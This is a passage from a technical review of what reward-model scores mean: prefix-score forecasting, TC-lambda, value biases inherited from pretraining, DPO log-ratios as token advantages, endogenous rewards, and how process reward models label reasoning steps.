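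Like any value, a TCRM prefix score depends on who continues the text, which here means the people and models that wrote the responses in the preference dataset, good and bad. In one of Nikulkov's examples, a question about the capital of Italy, the score dips after "It is" and climbs once "Rome" appears. The reward model gives a higher final score to the bare answer, so opening with filler words lowers the expected final score even though "It is" isn't false.

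A drop in the score measures how responses in the data fared after similar text, so it doesn't necessarily mark where this response went wrong.

Nikulkov trained on one dataset and evaluated on another to test sensitivity to the data. Accuracy on first halves fell by roughly as much as accuracy on full responses, which suggests that scores for partial responses are about as robust to new text as scores for full ones. But this test changes the prompts and the writers at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the writer. A direct test would have two policies finish the same prefixes many times and compare each policy's average final scores with the forecast.

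The forecast can become less accurate during reinforcement learning because the policy keeps changing. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, normally trains a separate value model alongside the policy. Nikulkov replaced that value model with a frozen TCRM model that also supplied the reward. This reduced peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, and the resulting policy scored about the same on a separate reward model. Another version added a small trainable component so that the value forecast could adapt. A language model acting as judge preferred the policy from this version on 33.7% of prompts and the ordinary PPO policy on 34.3%. On the rest, the judge either declared a tie or changed its choice with the order in which the responses were shown.

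The frozen model's success is weaker evidence of accurate values than it seems. With the settings in these runs, PPO computes a token's advantage as the final score minus the value forecast at that token, so an inaccurate forecast makes training noisier but does not bias it. Nikulkov also applied the KL penalty outside the reward. Otherwise the value model would have had to predict future penalties, which a reward model's forecast of the final score does not include.

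Finding mistakes is harder. The ProcessBench benchmark tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in solutions to mathematical problems. A TCRM model with 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematical solutions labelled only by their final answers, scored 44.9 on average, against 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for each step. Size accounts for little of the gap, as a step-labelled model with 7 billion parameters scored 73.5. The same TCRM method applied to general preference data scored only 23.7. Learning to forecast the outcome evidently helps a model locate errors, but far less than training on labels that mark them.

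### Forecasting a label instead of a score

TC-lambda, the earlier method in the table, comes from Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*. They trained classifiers to predict a label, such as the topic of a text or the correctness of a solution, from the first few tokens. A correct classifier must satisfy the following condition:

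P(label, given the text so far) = average over next tokens of P(label, given the text plus that token)

TC-lambda applies the martingale property to probabilities. The usual training method moves the prediction at every token towards the true label, while TC-lambda moves it towards a mixture of the true label and the model's own predictions at later tokens. The coefficient lambda sets the mixture. At 1, the target is the true label alone, and at 0, the target for each prediction before the last is the next prediction alone. Values between 0.8 and 0.98 worked best for classifying whole texts.

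Learning from later predictions can reduce the amount of data needed. A single text provides only one label for its beginning, and that label may depend more on what came afterwards. Many other texts may pass through the state it reaches a little later, so the prediction there draws on all their labels. In a toy process with W possible states at each step, Maystre and colleagues prove that this makes the squared error of the earliest predictions W times smaller once there is plenty of data. The proof doesn't apply to language models, because long texts almost never pass through identical states, but they still showed part of the benefit. On a set of medical abstracts, the usual method needed a model about ten times larger to match TC-lambda.

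They also trained a verifier on solutions to grade-school math problems. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,473 problems, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. After only 8 tokens of a new solution, the verifier ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time. When the researchers started twice as many solutions and dropped the half that the verifier ranked lower after 10 tokens, they matched the accuracy of ordinary selection with 23% to 33% fewer tokens.

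Here the continuation policy is clear, because the same small model wrote both the training solutions and the ones being judged. The target is also an observed fact, whereas TCRM uses the reward model's own output. The verifier predicts a probability, which has a fixed scale, but that doesn't supply the missing zero. Half of the training solutions to every problem were correct by design, so before the first token the right prediction is 50% whether the problem is easy or nearly impossible. The verifier learned which attempts look promising compared with others at the same problem, so its output isn't the model's real chance of success.

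Nikulkov's version of TC-lambda replaces the labels with the reward model's final score, so it closely resembles TCRM. It scored lower than TCRM on first halves at every model size tested, though by only 2.4 points at 14 billion parameters.

### What else gets into the number

A reward model's estimate of the return is only as good as the judgement behind it, and the comparisons used in training leave room for other things to influence the score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten openly available reward models, nine of them among the top twenty on the RewardBench benchmark. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma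 2.

On the same question, the models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, so a raw score means little unless you know which model produced it. The rankings also differed. A Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" near the top, while a Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence for the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code for the Llama-based one. Both models gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety datasets, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words along with the abuse.

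Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This held for eight of the ten models on "the greatest thing ever", and for five after correcting for positive words being more common. On "the worst thing ever", it held for eight even with that correction. A word's frequency is no evidence of whether it is a good answer, but it is closely related to the next-token probabilities that the network learned before it became a reward model.

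The researchers compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million choices that more than 12,000 people had made between things, people and concepts on a website. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between the models and the people, and 0.55 between pairs of models. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320th. Some disagreement is expected, because the site's users aren't a representative sample and were choosing between pictures with captions. One-word answers are also unusual inputs for a reward model. Still, the models' rankings were much closer to one another than to the people's, which suggests that the models' scores have something in common besides human taste.

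Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced part of it to pretraining in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave ten reward models 54 versions of the question and used a psychologists' word list that separates agency (success, skill, freedom) from communion (love, family, friendship). When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

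Before any reward training, the Llama and Gemma language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words. To rule out differences in data or method, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A Llama-Gemma gap also remained in another group's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities.

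This looks like another form of the missing-zero problem. Few annotators compare "freedom" with "love", so the data hardly constrain the difference between their scores, and the reward model keeps much of what it inherited from the base model. More comparisons help only to the extent that they constrain that difference. For a response unlike anything the annotators saw, the score may depend more on the base model than on the annotators' preferences.

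Annotators also influence the score. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a language model to write grading instructions that would lead an AI judge to the same choices as a given reward model. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users, the instructions that worked best told the judge to favour a confident tone, acceptance of the user's premise, and concrete output such as code or lists, even with "minor inaccuracies". For one trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies, the best instructions told the judge to give more weight to accuracy and to following instructions exactly.

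The judge agreed with the first reward model on only about 76% of comparisons, so the instructions are a partial description. They can still show where the score differs from what a developer wants. In the same study, a reward model for web pages, trained on people's judgements of appearance, gave the higher score to a page with a better layout but broken buttons.

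## What is the log-probability ratio of a DPO-trained model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains no separate reward model, so a developer who wants a score uses the implicit reward. For a whole response, this is the response's reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and for a single token it is an advantage. Both results follow from the KL-penalized training objective and assume that training has found the best policy.

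### Whole responses

Let p(y) be the policy's probability of a response y to some prompt, ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The implicit reward, or log-ratio, is

log-ratio(y) = beta × log( p(y) / ref(y) )

The objective is the policy's average of r(y) − log-ratio(y). The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

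p*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = beta × log( p*(y) / ref(y) ) + beta × log Z

Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy p,

objective = beta × log Z − beta × KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best policy and its objective is beta × log Z. This is the soft value of the prompt, V(prompt), so for the best policy

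log-ratio(y) = r(y) − V(prompt)

In the two-token example with beta = 1, Z is 3.456 and its logarithm is 1.240. The probability of *ac* rises from 0.25 to 0.5344, so its log-ratio is 0.760, which is 2 − 1.240.

DPO uses this result in reverse. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and V(prompt) cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. The developer can therefore replace the rewards with log-ratios and train the policy directly:

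loss = −log logistic( log-ratio(preferred) − log-ratio(rejected) )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is 0 and the loss is 0.693 per pair. As the loss falls, the policy's log-ratios better predict the annotators' choices.

Unlike an explicit reward model's score, whose zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, a log-ratio is 0 when the response's reward equals the prompt's soft value, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. Log-ratios still aren't comparable across prompts, since an excellent answer to an easy prompt and a mediocre answer to a hard one can have the same log-ratio.

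### One token at a time

The derivation so far treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues carried it over to single tokens. At each point in the text, the best policy chooses its next-token probabilities to maximise the average of

Q(token) − beta × log( p(token) / ref(token) )

Here Q is the soft Q-value, the token's reward plus the soft value of the text that results. This is the same problem as before with Q in place of r, so it has the same solution:

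p*(token) = ref(token) × exp(Q(token) / beta) / Z

Z now sums over the possible next tokens, and beta × log Z is the soft value at this point, V(now). Taking logarithms gives

beta × log( p*(token) / ref(token) ) = Q(token) − V(now) = r(token) + V(next) − V(now)

The token's log-ratio is therefore its optimal soft advantage. With the example's soft values, the formula gives:

| Token | Reward | V(next) | V(now) | Log-ratio | Reference probability | Best policy's probability |
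|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1.434 | 1.240 | +0.194 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 1.240 | −0.240 | 0.5 | 0.393 |
| *c* after *a* | 2 | 0 | 1.434 | +0.566 | 0.5 | 0.881 |
| *d* after *a* | 0 | 0 | 1.434 | −1.434 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| *c* or *d* after *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Summing the per-token terms over a response cancels the intermediate values, as in any potential-based shaping, and leaves the return minus the value at the start. For *ac*, the sum is 0.194 + 0.566 = 0.760, which matches the whole-response calculation.

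*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) restates the token result for the usual case in which the only reward comes at the end. A token's Q-value is then the soft value of the text ending in that token, so each log-ratio is the difference between two successive Q-values (2 − 1.434 = 0.566 for *c* after *a*). The log-ratios of an unfinished response therefore add up to the Q-value of its latest token minus the start value.

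### Reward, advantage or Q-value?

Papers describe the token score in several ways. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, call it a token-level reward and use it to pick the 30% of tokens they train another model on. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes it as a local deviation from the reference model. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) defines it as an advantage, as do Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Rafailov and colleagues call the language model a Q-function in their title.

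"Advantage" is the most exact of these names, but "reward" is defensible because an advantage can serve as a reward without changing the best policy. Yang and colleagues write each token's original reward as its log-ratio plus V(now) − V(next), sum these so that the intermediate values cancel, and call the remaining log-ratios a new reward function. The new rewards divide the total among the tokens differently from the old ones.

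The Q-function in the title refers to the model's logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues include the reference model's log-probability in Q:

Q'(token) = Q(token) + beta × log ref(token)

With this definition, the optimal policy's probability is exp((Q' − V) / beta). A language model converts logits into probabilities with a formula of the same form, so multiplying the logits by beta gives Q'.

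Q' mixes how good a token is with how likely the reference model is to produce it. Suppose two tokens both have a soft Q-value of 1, and the reference model gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. With beta = 1, their values of Q' are 0.895 and −1.303. The log-ratio of both is 0, which is correct because neither token is better. The notation can also mislead, since Q' − V equals beta × log p* and only Q − V equals the log-ratio.

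Logits also have an arbitrary level, since adding 5 to every logit at one point in the text changes no probability. If the logits are read as Q-values, however, the shift raises the reward of every token at that point by 5 and lowers the reward of the token leading there by 5. Rafailov and colleagues identify this freedom with potential-based shaping. The logits therefore don't determine a state's value without a further assumption about their level. Log-ratios don't have this problem, because they depend only on probabilities.

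### Why likelihoods fall

An ordinary advantage averages to zero under the policy it describes. A log-ratio doesn't. For any policy p,

the reference model's average log-ratio = −beta × KL(ref, p)

This is the definition of the KL divergence with its sign reversed and the two models in the opposite order from the training penalty. After *a*, the two log-ratios average (0.566 − 1.434) / 2 = −0.434 under the reference model. Under the best policy they average +0.328, because that policy usually picks *c*.

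The baseline for this advantage is the soft value, which lies between the average Q-values of the trained and reference policies. It is therefore not the average under either policy, although papers often describe the advantage as a comparison with the average action.

Rafailov and colleagues use the negative average to explain why DPO training often makes preferred responses less likely, not just rejected ones. Developers usually fine-tune a model on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference model, so those responses are roughly what the reference model would write. Their log-ratios start at 0, and their average must be negative once the policy has moved away from the reference model.

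A test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts fitted this account. With the initial fine-tuning, the log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. Without that fine-tuning, the average log-ratio showed little trend, and the log-ratio of preferred summaries stayed above 0.

The same thing happens in the example even when training succeeds completely. An annotator prefers *bc* to *ad*, but the best policy lowers the probability of *bc* from 0.25 to 0.197. It lowers the probability of *ad* further, to 0.072, and shifts the lost probability to *ac*.

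A falling likelihood is therefore consistent with both successful and failed training. The formula holds for every policy that differs from the reference model, including bad ones, and it doesn't determine which responses gain the lost probability. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO may shift probability to responses outside the training data and overfit.

### What fixes the split between tokens

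Comparisons of finished responses determine only the total reward of each response, so if token rewards could take any value, the total could be divided among the tokens arbitrarily. Token probabilities are more constrained. If the rewards of all possible responses are known, the derivation determines p*(y) for each response, and the probability of a first token is the sum of p*(y) over the responses that begin with it. For *a*, that is 0.534 + 0.072 = 0.607, allowing for rounding. The probabilities of later tokens are determined in the same way, so there is only one way to split the total among the tokens.

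Real data are never that complete. Suppose that annotators compare only *ac* with *bc* and prefer *ac* 73% of the time. The loss is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by 1, and these two policies both achieve that:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of *a* first | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Probability of *c* after *a* | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Probability of *c* after *b* | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| Log-ratios of *ac*, token by token | 0.380, 0 | 0, 0.380 |
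| Log-ratios of *bc*, token by token | −0.620, 0 | 0, −0.620 |
| Total for *ad* | 0.380 | −0.620 |
| Total for *bd* | −0.620 | 0.380 |

Policy 1 assigns all the credit to the first token, and Policy 2 assigns it all to the second. They have the same loss but differ on whether *ad* is better than *bd*, a pair that no annotator saw. In this small problem, three comparisons that link all four responses, each repeated often enough, would determine whether *ad* is better. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token responses, so for real text the data directly determine very few such preferences.

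In practice, the split among tokens depends mostly on how the network generalises. The loss pushes up the log-probability of every token in a preferred response with equal weight, and pushes down that of every token in a rejected response. If both responses share an opening, its terms cancel exactly, so a pair provides information only about what comes after the responses diverge. Tokens otherwise acquire different scores because the network applies what it learns from one text to similar ones. If a phrase is equally common in preferred and rejected responses, the pushes roughly cancel, whereas a phrase found mainly in rejected responses loses probability.

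Yang and colleagues accept that data quality determines how well the log-ratio measures a token's contribution. They argue that a model trained on a random sample of the data will, on average, give lower rewards than one trained on all of it. To prove this, they assume that the policies trained on different samples average out to the policy trained on the full dataset. I don't think this follows from random sampling, because a policy isn't a simple average of its training examples.

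A single label per pair constrains the size of the log-ratios as poorly as it constrains the size of an explicit reward model's scores. The policy can widen the gap between two responses without limit by making one token of the rejected response less and less likely. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared token probabilities before and after DPO and found that most of the change was in a small share of tokens, especially when beta was small. The log-probability of some tokens fell by about 10, making them roughly 22,000 times less likely.

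Such a change must be multiplied by beta to give an advantage. At beta = 0.01, a fall of 10 in log-probability is an advantage of only −0.1. A large change in probability could therefore be the correct response to a small difference in quality, but it could also be a side effect of sparse data, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

### Optimal for which reward?

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a given reference model and beta, every set of token rewards has exactly one optimal soft Q-function and every Q-function belongs to exactly one set of token rewards. Working backwards from the end of the text turns rewards into Q-values, and subtracting the value of the text that follows each token, along with the reference term if Q includes it, turns Q-values back into rewards. Two different sets of rewards can't share a Q-function, because at the last token where the rewards differ,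 everything later is the same, so the Q-values must differ. The proof relies on the fact that text only grows, so the model can never return to an earlier state.

One consequence is that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is a very weak statement, because such a reward can be constructed for any policy. Take any policy p and let each token's reward be its log-ratio. At every point, the reference model's average of exp(log-ratio / beta) is the sum of p's probabilities, which is 1, so the soft value is log 1 = 0 everywhere. The best policy for these rewards is then p itself. A policy that follows *a* with *d* nine times out of ten is optimal if the reward is 0.588 for *d* and −1.609 for *c*, even though the annotators in the example want the opposite.

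A second theorem is that, for any token rewards, some policy has log-ratios that differ from those rewards only by potential-based shaping. This shaping doesn't change preferences between complete responses to the same prompt, so DPO can in principle learn any preferences that an explicit model of token rewards could express.

A DPO-trained model's log-ratio is always an exact advantage for the reward it implies, but whether it is a good estimate of the intended advantage is an empirical question. Neither theorem shows that training will recover the intended reward. That requires the annotators' choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model with that reward, and the comparisons to cover enough text to rule out the alternatives.

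### Random environments

When a language model acts as an agent, its context includes text it didn't write, such as a customer's reply or the output of a search tool, so the next state is partly random. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies which parts of the theory still hold in this case.

The advantage formula does. The Q-value now contains an average over what might happen next:

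Q(token) = r(token) + average of V(next)

The policy still makes the same choice at each point, and deriving the best probabilities from Q didn't require the next state to be certain. The log-ratio is therefore still Q(token) − V(now), and computing it doesn't require knowing how the environment behaves.

The sum over a whole run is different, because the average value of the next state no longer cancels against the value of the state that actually occurs. Collecting the terms gives

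return = V(start) + sum of log-ratios + sum of luck

where luck is V(next) minus its average, each time the environment responds.

Suppose an agent can either guess an answer, which always gives a return of 1, or call a search tool, which gives a return of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The reference model chooses each action with probability 0.5, and beta is 1. Both actions have a Q-value of 1, so the value at the start is 1 and both log-ratios are 0. A successful search and a failed one therefore have the same total log-ratio, although their returns are 2 and 0.

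The value of searching is also the plain average of its two outcomes, because no policy can influence a coin toss. In the two-token example, the same two outcomes after *a* had a soft value of 1.434, because the policy could make the better one more likely.

The total log-ratio is therefore a poor measure of the reward a run earned but, like regret, arguably a better measure of how well the agent chose its actions.

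Oh and colleagues apply the result to models trained by reinforcement learning, where it needs stronger assumptions than in DPO because the reward comes from outside the policy. If training stops early, the log-ratio is still the advantage for some reward, but not for the one the developer used. They assume that released models are close to optimal and admit that outsiders can hardly check this. Outsiders usually don't know beta either, so even if the assumption holds, they recover the advantage only up to an unknown positive scale.

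Many developers also train without an explicit KL penalty and use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has the same effect as a KL penalty. They show that if the probability ratio stays between 1 − epsilon and 1 + epsilon, the KL divergence is at most about epsilon² / 2. But the derivation that makes the log-ratio an advantage needs the specific trade-off between reward and KL that the penalty creates, not just a policy close to the reference model. Clipping also normally limits only how far each update moves the policy, so after thousands of updates the policy may be far from the original reference model.

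### Models trained without comparisons

If every language model is optimal for some reward, then so is one that has only learned to predict text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, propose extracting this "endogenous reward" and using it in place of a trained reward model. They assume that the writers of the training text chose their words as if maximising an unknown reward plus a bonus for randomness, with coefficient alpha. Reading the logits as Q-values then gives

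endogenous reward(token) = alpha × log p(token) + V(now) − V(next)

This formula has no reference model. When the rewards are summed over a response, the values cancel again and leave alpha × log p(response) + V(start). The endogenous reward therefore ranks two answers to the same prompt by their probability under the model. The rewards of individual tokens are less meaningful because they depend on the arbitrary level of the logits.

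Li and colleagues concede that this method cannot recover the writers' true reward, even with perfect knowledge of how the writers behave, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. They instead bound the error in predicting preferences. If the model's log-probability for every token is within epsilon of the writers', the predicted preference probabilities are off by at most alpha × H × epsilon / 2, where H is the length of the response. With alpha = 1 and 500 tokens, the bound is informative only if the model's log-probabilities are within 0.004 of the writers' for every possible token in every context, and no real model is likely to be that accurate on rare tokens.

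The experiments were more encouraging. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model picked the better response 70.2% of the time, against 70.1% for the best of the trained reward models in the comparison. Its accuracy was 84.7% on chat and 91.2% on safety, but 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The chat model's developers had already trained it on preferences, so its success is weak evidence of what next-token prediction alone provides.

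The endogenous reward also changes with the instructions. It matched academic preferences 77% of the time when the prompt asked for an academic style, but only 30% of the time when the prompt asked for entertainment. This is useful for a developer who wants an adjustable judge, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model contains one particular reward.

Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward can improve a model, so that the gap between it and the expert writers grows in proportion to the length of the response instead of the square of the length. The reward of a finished response is its log-probability plus a constant, so a policy that maximises this reward without any penalty writes the most probable response. The gain comes from concentrating probability on responses that were already likely, and Li and colleagues note that repeating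 the process adds nothing. In their test, this training raised a mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reference model and reinterprets supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The paper starts with the problem of matching the examples, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. It rewrites this problem as a search for a reward function, then substitutes the log-ratio for the reward. If total variation distance is used to measure the mismatch, the result is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Fine-tuning would then raise the implicit reward of the examples, much as DPO raises the implicit reward of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. However, the substitution is exact only for rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, and the derivation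 doesn't impose that limit.

In this account, the base model is already optimal for an unknown initial reward, which Wang and colleagues say may be very different from the one that matters in use. They also note that differentiating the fine-tuning loss removes the reference model's probabilities, which are constants, so nothing keeps the policy near the base model. They therefore tried smaller learning rates for fine-tuning, and the resulting models did better after DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 12.5% to 16.7%. This is useful practical advice but weak support for the theory, since smaller learning rates can help fine-tuning for many other reasons.

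Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether logits can be read as Q-values. They computed a value from the logits at the end of each reasoning step in solutions to math problems, then checked whether different models ranked the steps similarly. Four models trained from the same base model on different quarters of one dataset agreed almost perfectly, and the correlation was positive for every pair of models they tried. To treat these numbers as values, they had to assume that the arbitrary level of the logits varies less from state to state than the value does. The agreement doesn't establish this, because models with similar training could share the same arbitrary levels. They didn't check whether steps with higher values led to correct answers more often.

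## What do step-by-step scores of reasoning predict?

A process reward model's scores predict different things depending on how its developers labelled the training steps. Some labels record whether a step is correct. Others record whether a model that continued from the step reached the right answer, so the score forecasts success from that point. A model can be likely to fail after a correct step or to recover from a wrong one, so two well-trained process reward models can score the same step differently.

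### How developers label a step

The most direct way to score reasoning steps is to have people label them. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels on language-model solutions to MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A step was negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and positive if it was correct and made progress. In most of the data, the labels stop at the first negative step.

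At test time the researchers counted neutral steps as positive, so the score estimates the probability that a labeller would find nothing wrong with the step. They multiplied these probabilities to get the probability that the whole solution is correct. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each problem solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, clearly more than using an outcome reward model or a majority vote.

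Human labels are expensive. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a second language model, the completer, which finishes the solution N times from the step in question. A program compares each final answer with the known one and computes one of two labels:

soft label = share of the N continuations that succeed

hard label = 1 if any of the N continuations succeeds, otherwise 0

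The soft label estimates the step's Q-value when the completer is the continuation policy and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The hard label is closer to a best case, because one correct continuation out of N is enough to make it 1. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which for eight continuations is 57% when p = 0.1 and 99.6% when p = 0.5. As N grows, the label becomes 1 for any step from which the completer has some chance of success. Shao and colleagues trained their main model on hard labels with N = 8, so its score isn't strictly a Q-value, although they found that verifiers trained on either label performed about the same.

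*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines correctness by the best case, so a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. This definition assumes that a solution with a wrong step never reaches the right answer, but real solutions with wrong steps often do.

A fourth approach trains the model to rank steps instead of predicting a probability. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, define a step's Q-value as the log-odds of reaching the right answer under an ideal policy. They assume the policy usually follows a correct step with another correct one, and succeeds more often from a correct state than from a wrong one. The Q-value then rises with each correct step and falls with each further wrong step, with a large gap between correct and wrong steps. For example, suppose the policy succeeds 90%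 of the time after a correct fifth step and 10% of the time after a wrong one, and a correct fourth step leads to a correct fifth step 95% of the time. The chance of success after a correct fourth step is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, a little below the 0.9 after a correct fifth step.

The training loss pushes the scores into this order. The proof assumes that all correct states at a given point are equally promising, so it doesn't cover a valid step that makes the problem harder to finish. Even so, when Li and Li used the ranking to select among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 51.4%, compared with 39.8% for a model trained to classify steps separately.

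### Where correctness and prospects come apart

In one example from Lightman and colleagues, the problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The model that wrote their solutions succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts, because it had to choose several trigonometric identities in an order that isn't obvious. A correct solution begins by rewriting the tangent as sine over cosine. If at least a tenth of all attempts begin with this step, at most 1% of those can succeed, because the overall success rate is only 0.1%. The step's Q-value under that model is then at most 0.01, even though the step is correct.

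For the opposite case, suppose a solution computes the distance between two points and writes 2 − 5 = 3. The step is wrong, but the next one squares the result, and both 3 and −3 square to 9. If the completer finishes such problems correctly 90% of the time, the labels are as follows:

| Step | Human label | Expected soft label | Hard label, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid first step of the trigonometry problem | correct | at most 0.01 | 0 at least 92% of the time |
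| 2 − 5 = 3, squared in the next step | incorrect | 0.9 | almost always 1 |

The model that completes a solution from a given step can also correct a mistake in that step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this self-correction as the main reason wrong steps get high labels, and later failures as the reason correct steps get low ones.

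### Do success rates measure correctness?

The first evidence came from Shao and colleagues, who labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. They compared these with hard labels, which mark a step correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer. With four continuations per step, the two sets of labels agreed 86% of the time. Agreement fell as they sampled more continuations, because more wrong steps led to a right answer at least once.

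On the harder problems in Lightman's dataset, Xie and colleagues found that labels produced with a completer agreed with people's labels only 61% to 67% of the time. Using a stronger completer didn't help, since agreement was 63% with a 32-billion-parameter general model and 66% with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to the completer's limitations. Those limitations explain why correct steps get low labels, but a more capable completer may also reach the right answer after more of the wrong steps, which would give those steps high labels.

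Xie and colleagues therefore had a language model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, agreement rose to 67–69%. The effect on training was larger, with a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first wrong step, rising from 30.4 to 44.3. The score reached 57.4 when they also trained in several rounds, replacing labels that differed sharply from the model's own predictions.

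They call the disagreements noise, arguing that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which completer continues it. That is reasonable for finding errors. But extra continuations only make the Q-value estimate more precise, and the Q-value of the trigonometry step is still close to zero. That low value is the right label for predicting whether the completer will succeed.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compares the main kinds of label on two tasks. One is best-of-8 selection, in which the process reward model picks one of eight solutions, and the choice counts as correct if its final answer is right.

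| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The models rank in the opposite order on the two tasks, as expected if the first predicts whether the answer will be correct and the last judges the steps. However, the best-of-8 results span only one point, and none beats a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2. The evidence for a difference in finding errors is much stronger.

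A more specific test is which way of combining step scores works best. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, but if each is a Q-value, the last score already accounts for the earlier steps. For example, a solution with Q-values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 is more likely to be right than one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, even though its product is lower (0.315 against 0.405). Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on sampled continuations, while the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on judgements. The trained models therefore seem to differ in roughly the way their labels do.

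They also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed for a step to count as correct. The model did better on both tasks as this threshold fell, and did best when a step counted as wrong only if all eight failed. This makes sense for finding errors, because on a hard problem only one of eight continuations from a valid step may succeed. Their strongest models used this rule and kept only the solutions for which a language-model judge placed the first error at the same step as the rule did. These are the step-labelled models that found errors much better than Nikulkov's temporally coherent reward model.

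Even labels about correctness depend on a convention. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and labels the first step that fails the check. This marks a true but unjustified step as an error, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the validity of the solution. Across three successive versions of one model, the number of errors flagged before ProcessBench's reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The researchers suspect the difference in convention explains most of this, but they haven't checked the early flags. Translation can also cause wrong labels. In one example, the mathematics is sound, but the step is labeled incorrect because the Lean version names a theorem in a form the software library doesn't accept.

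### Step scores from whole-response labels

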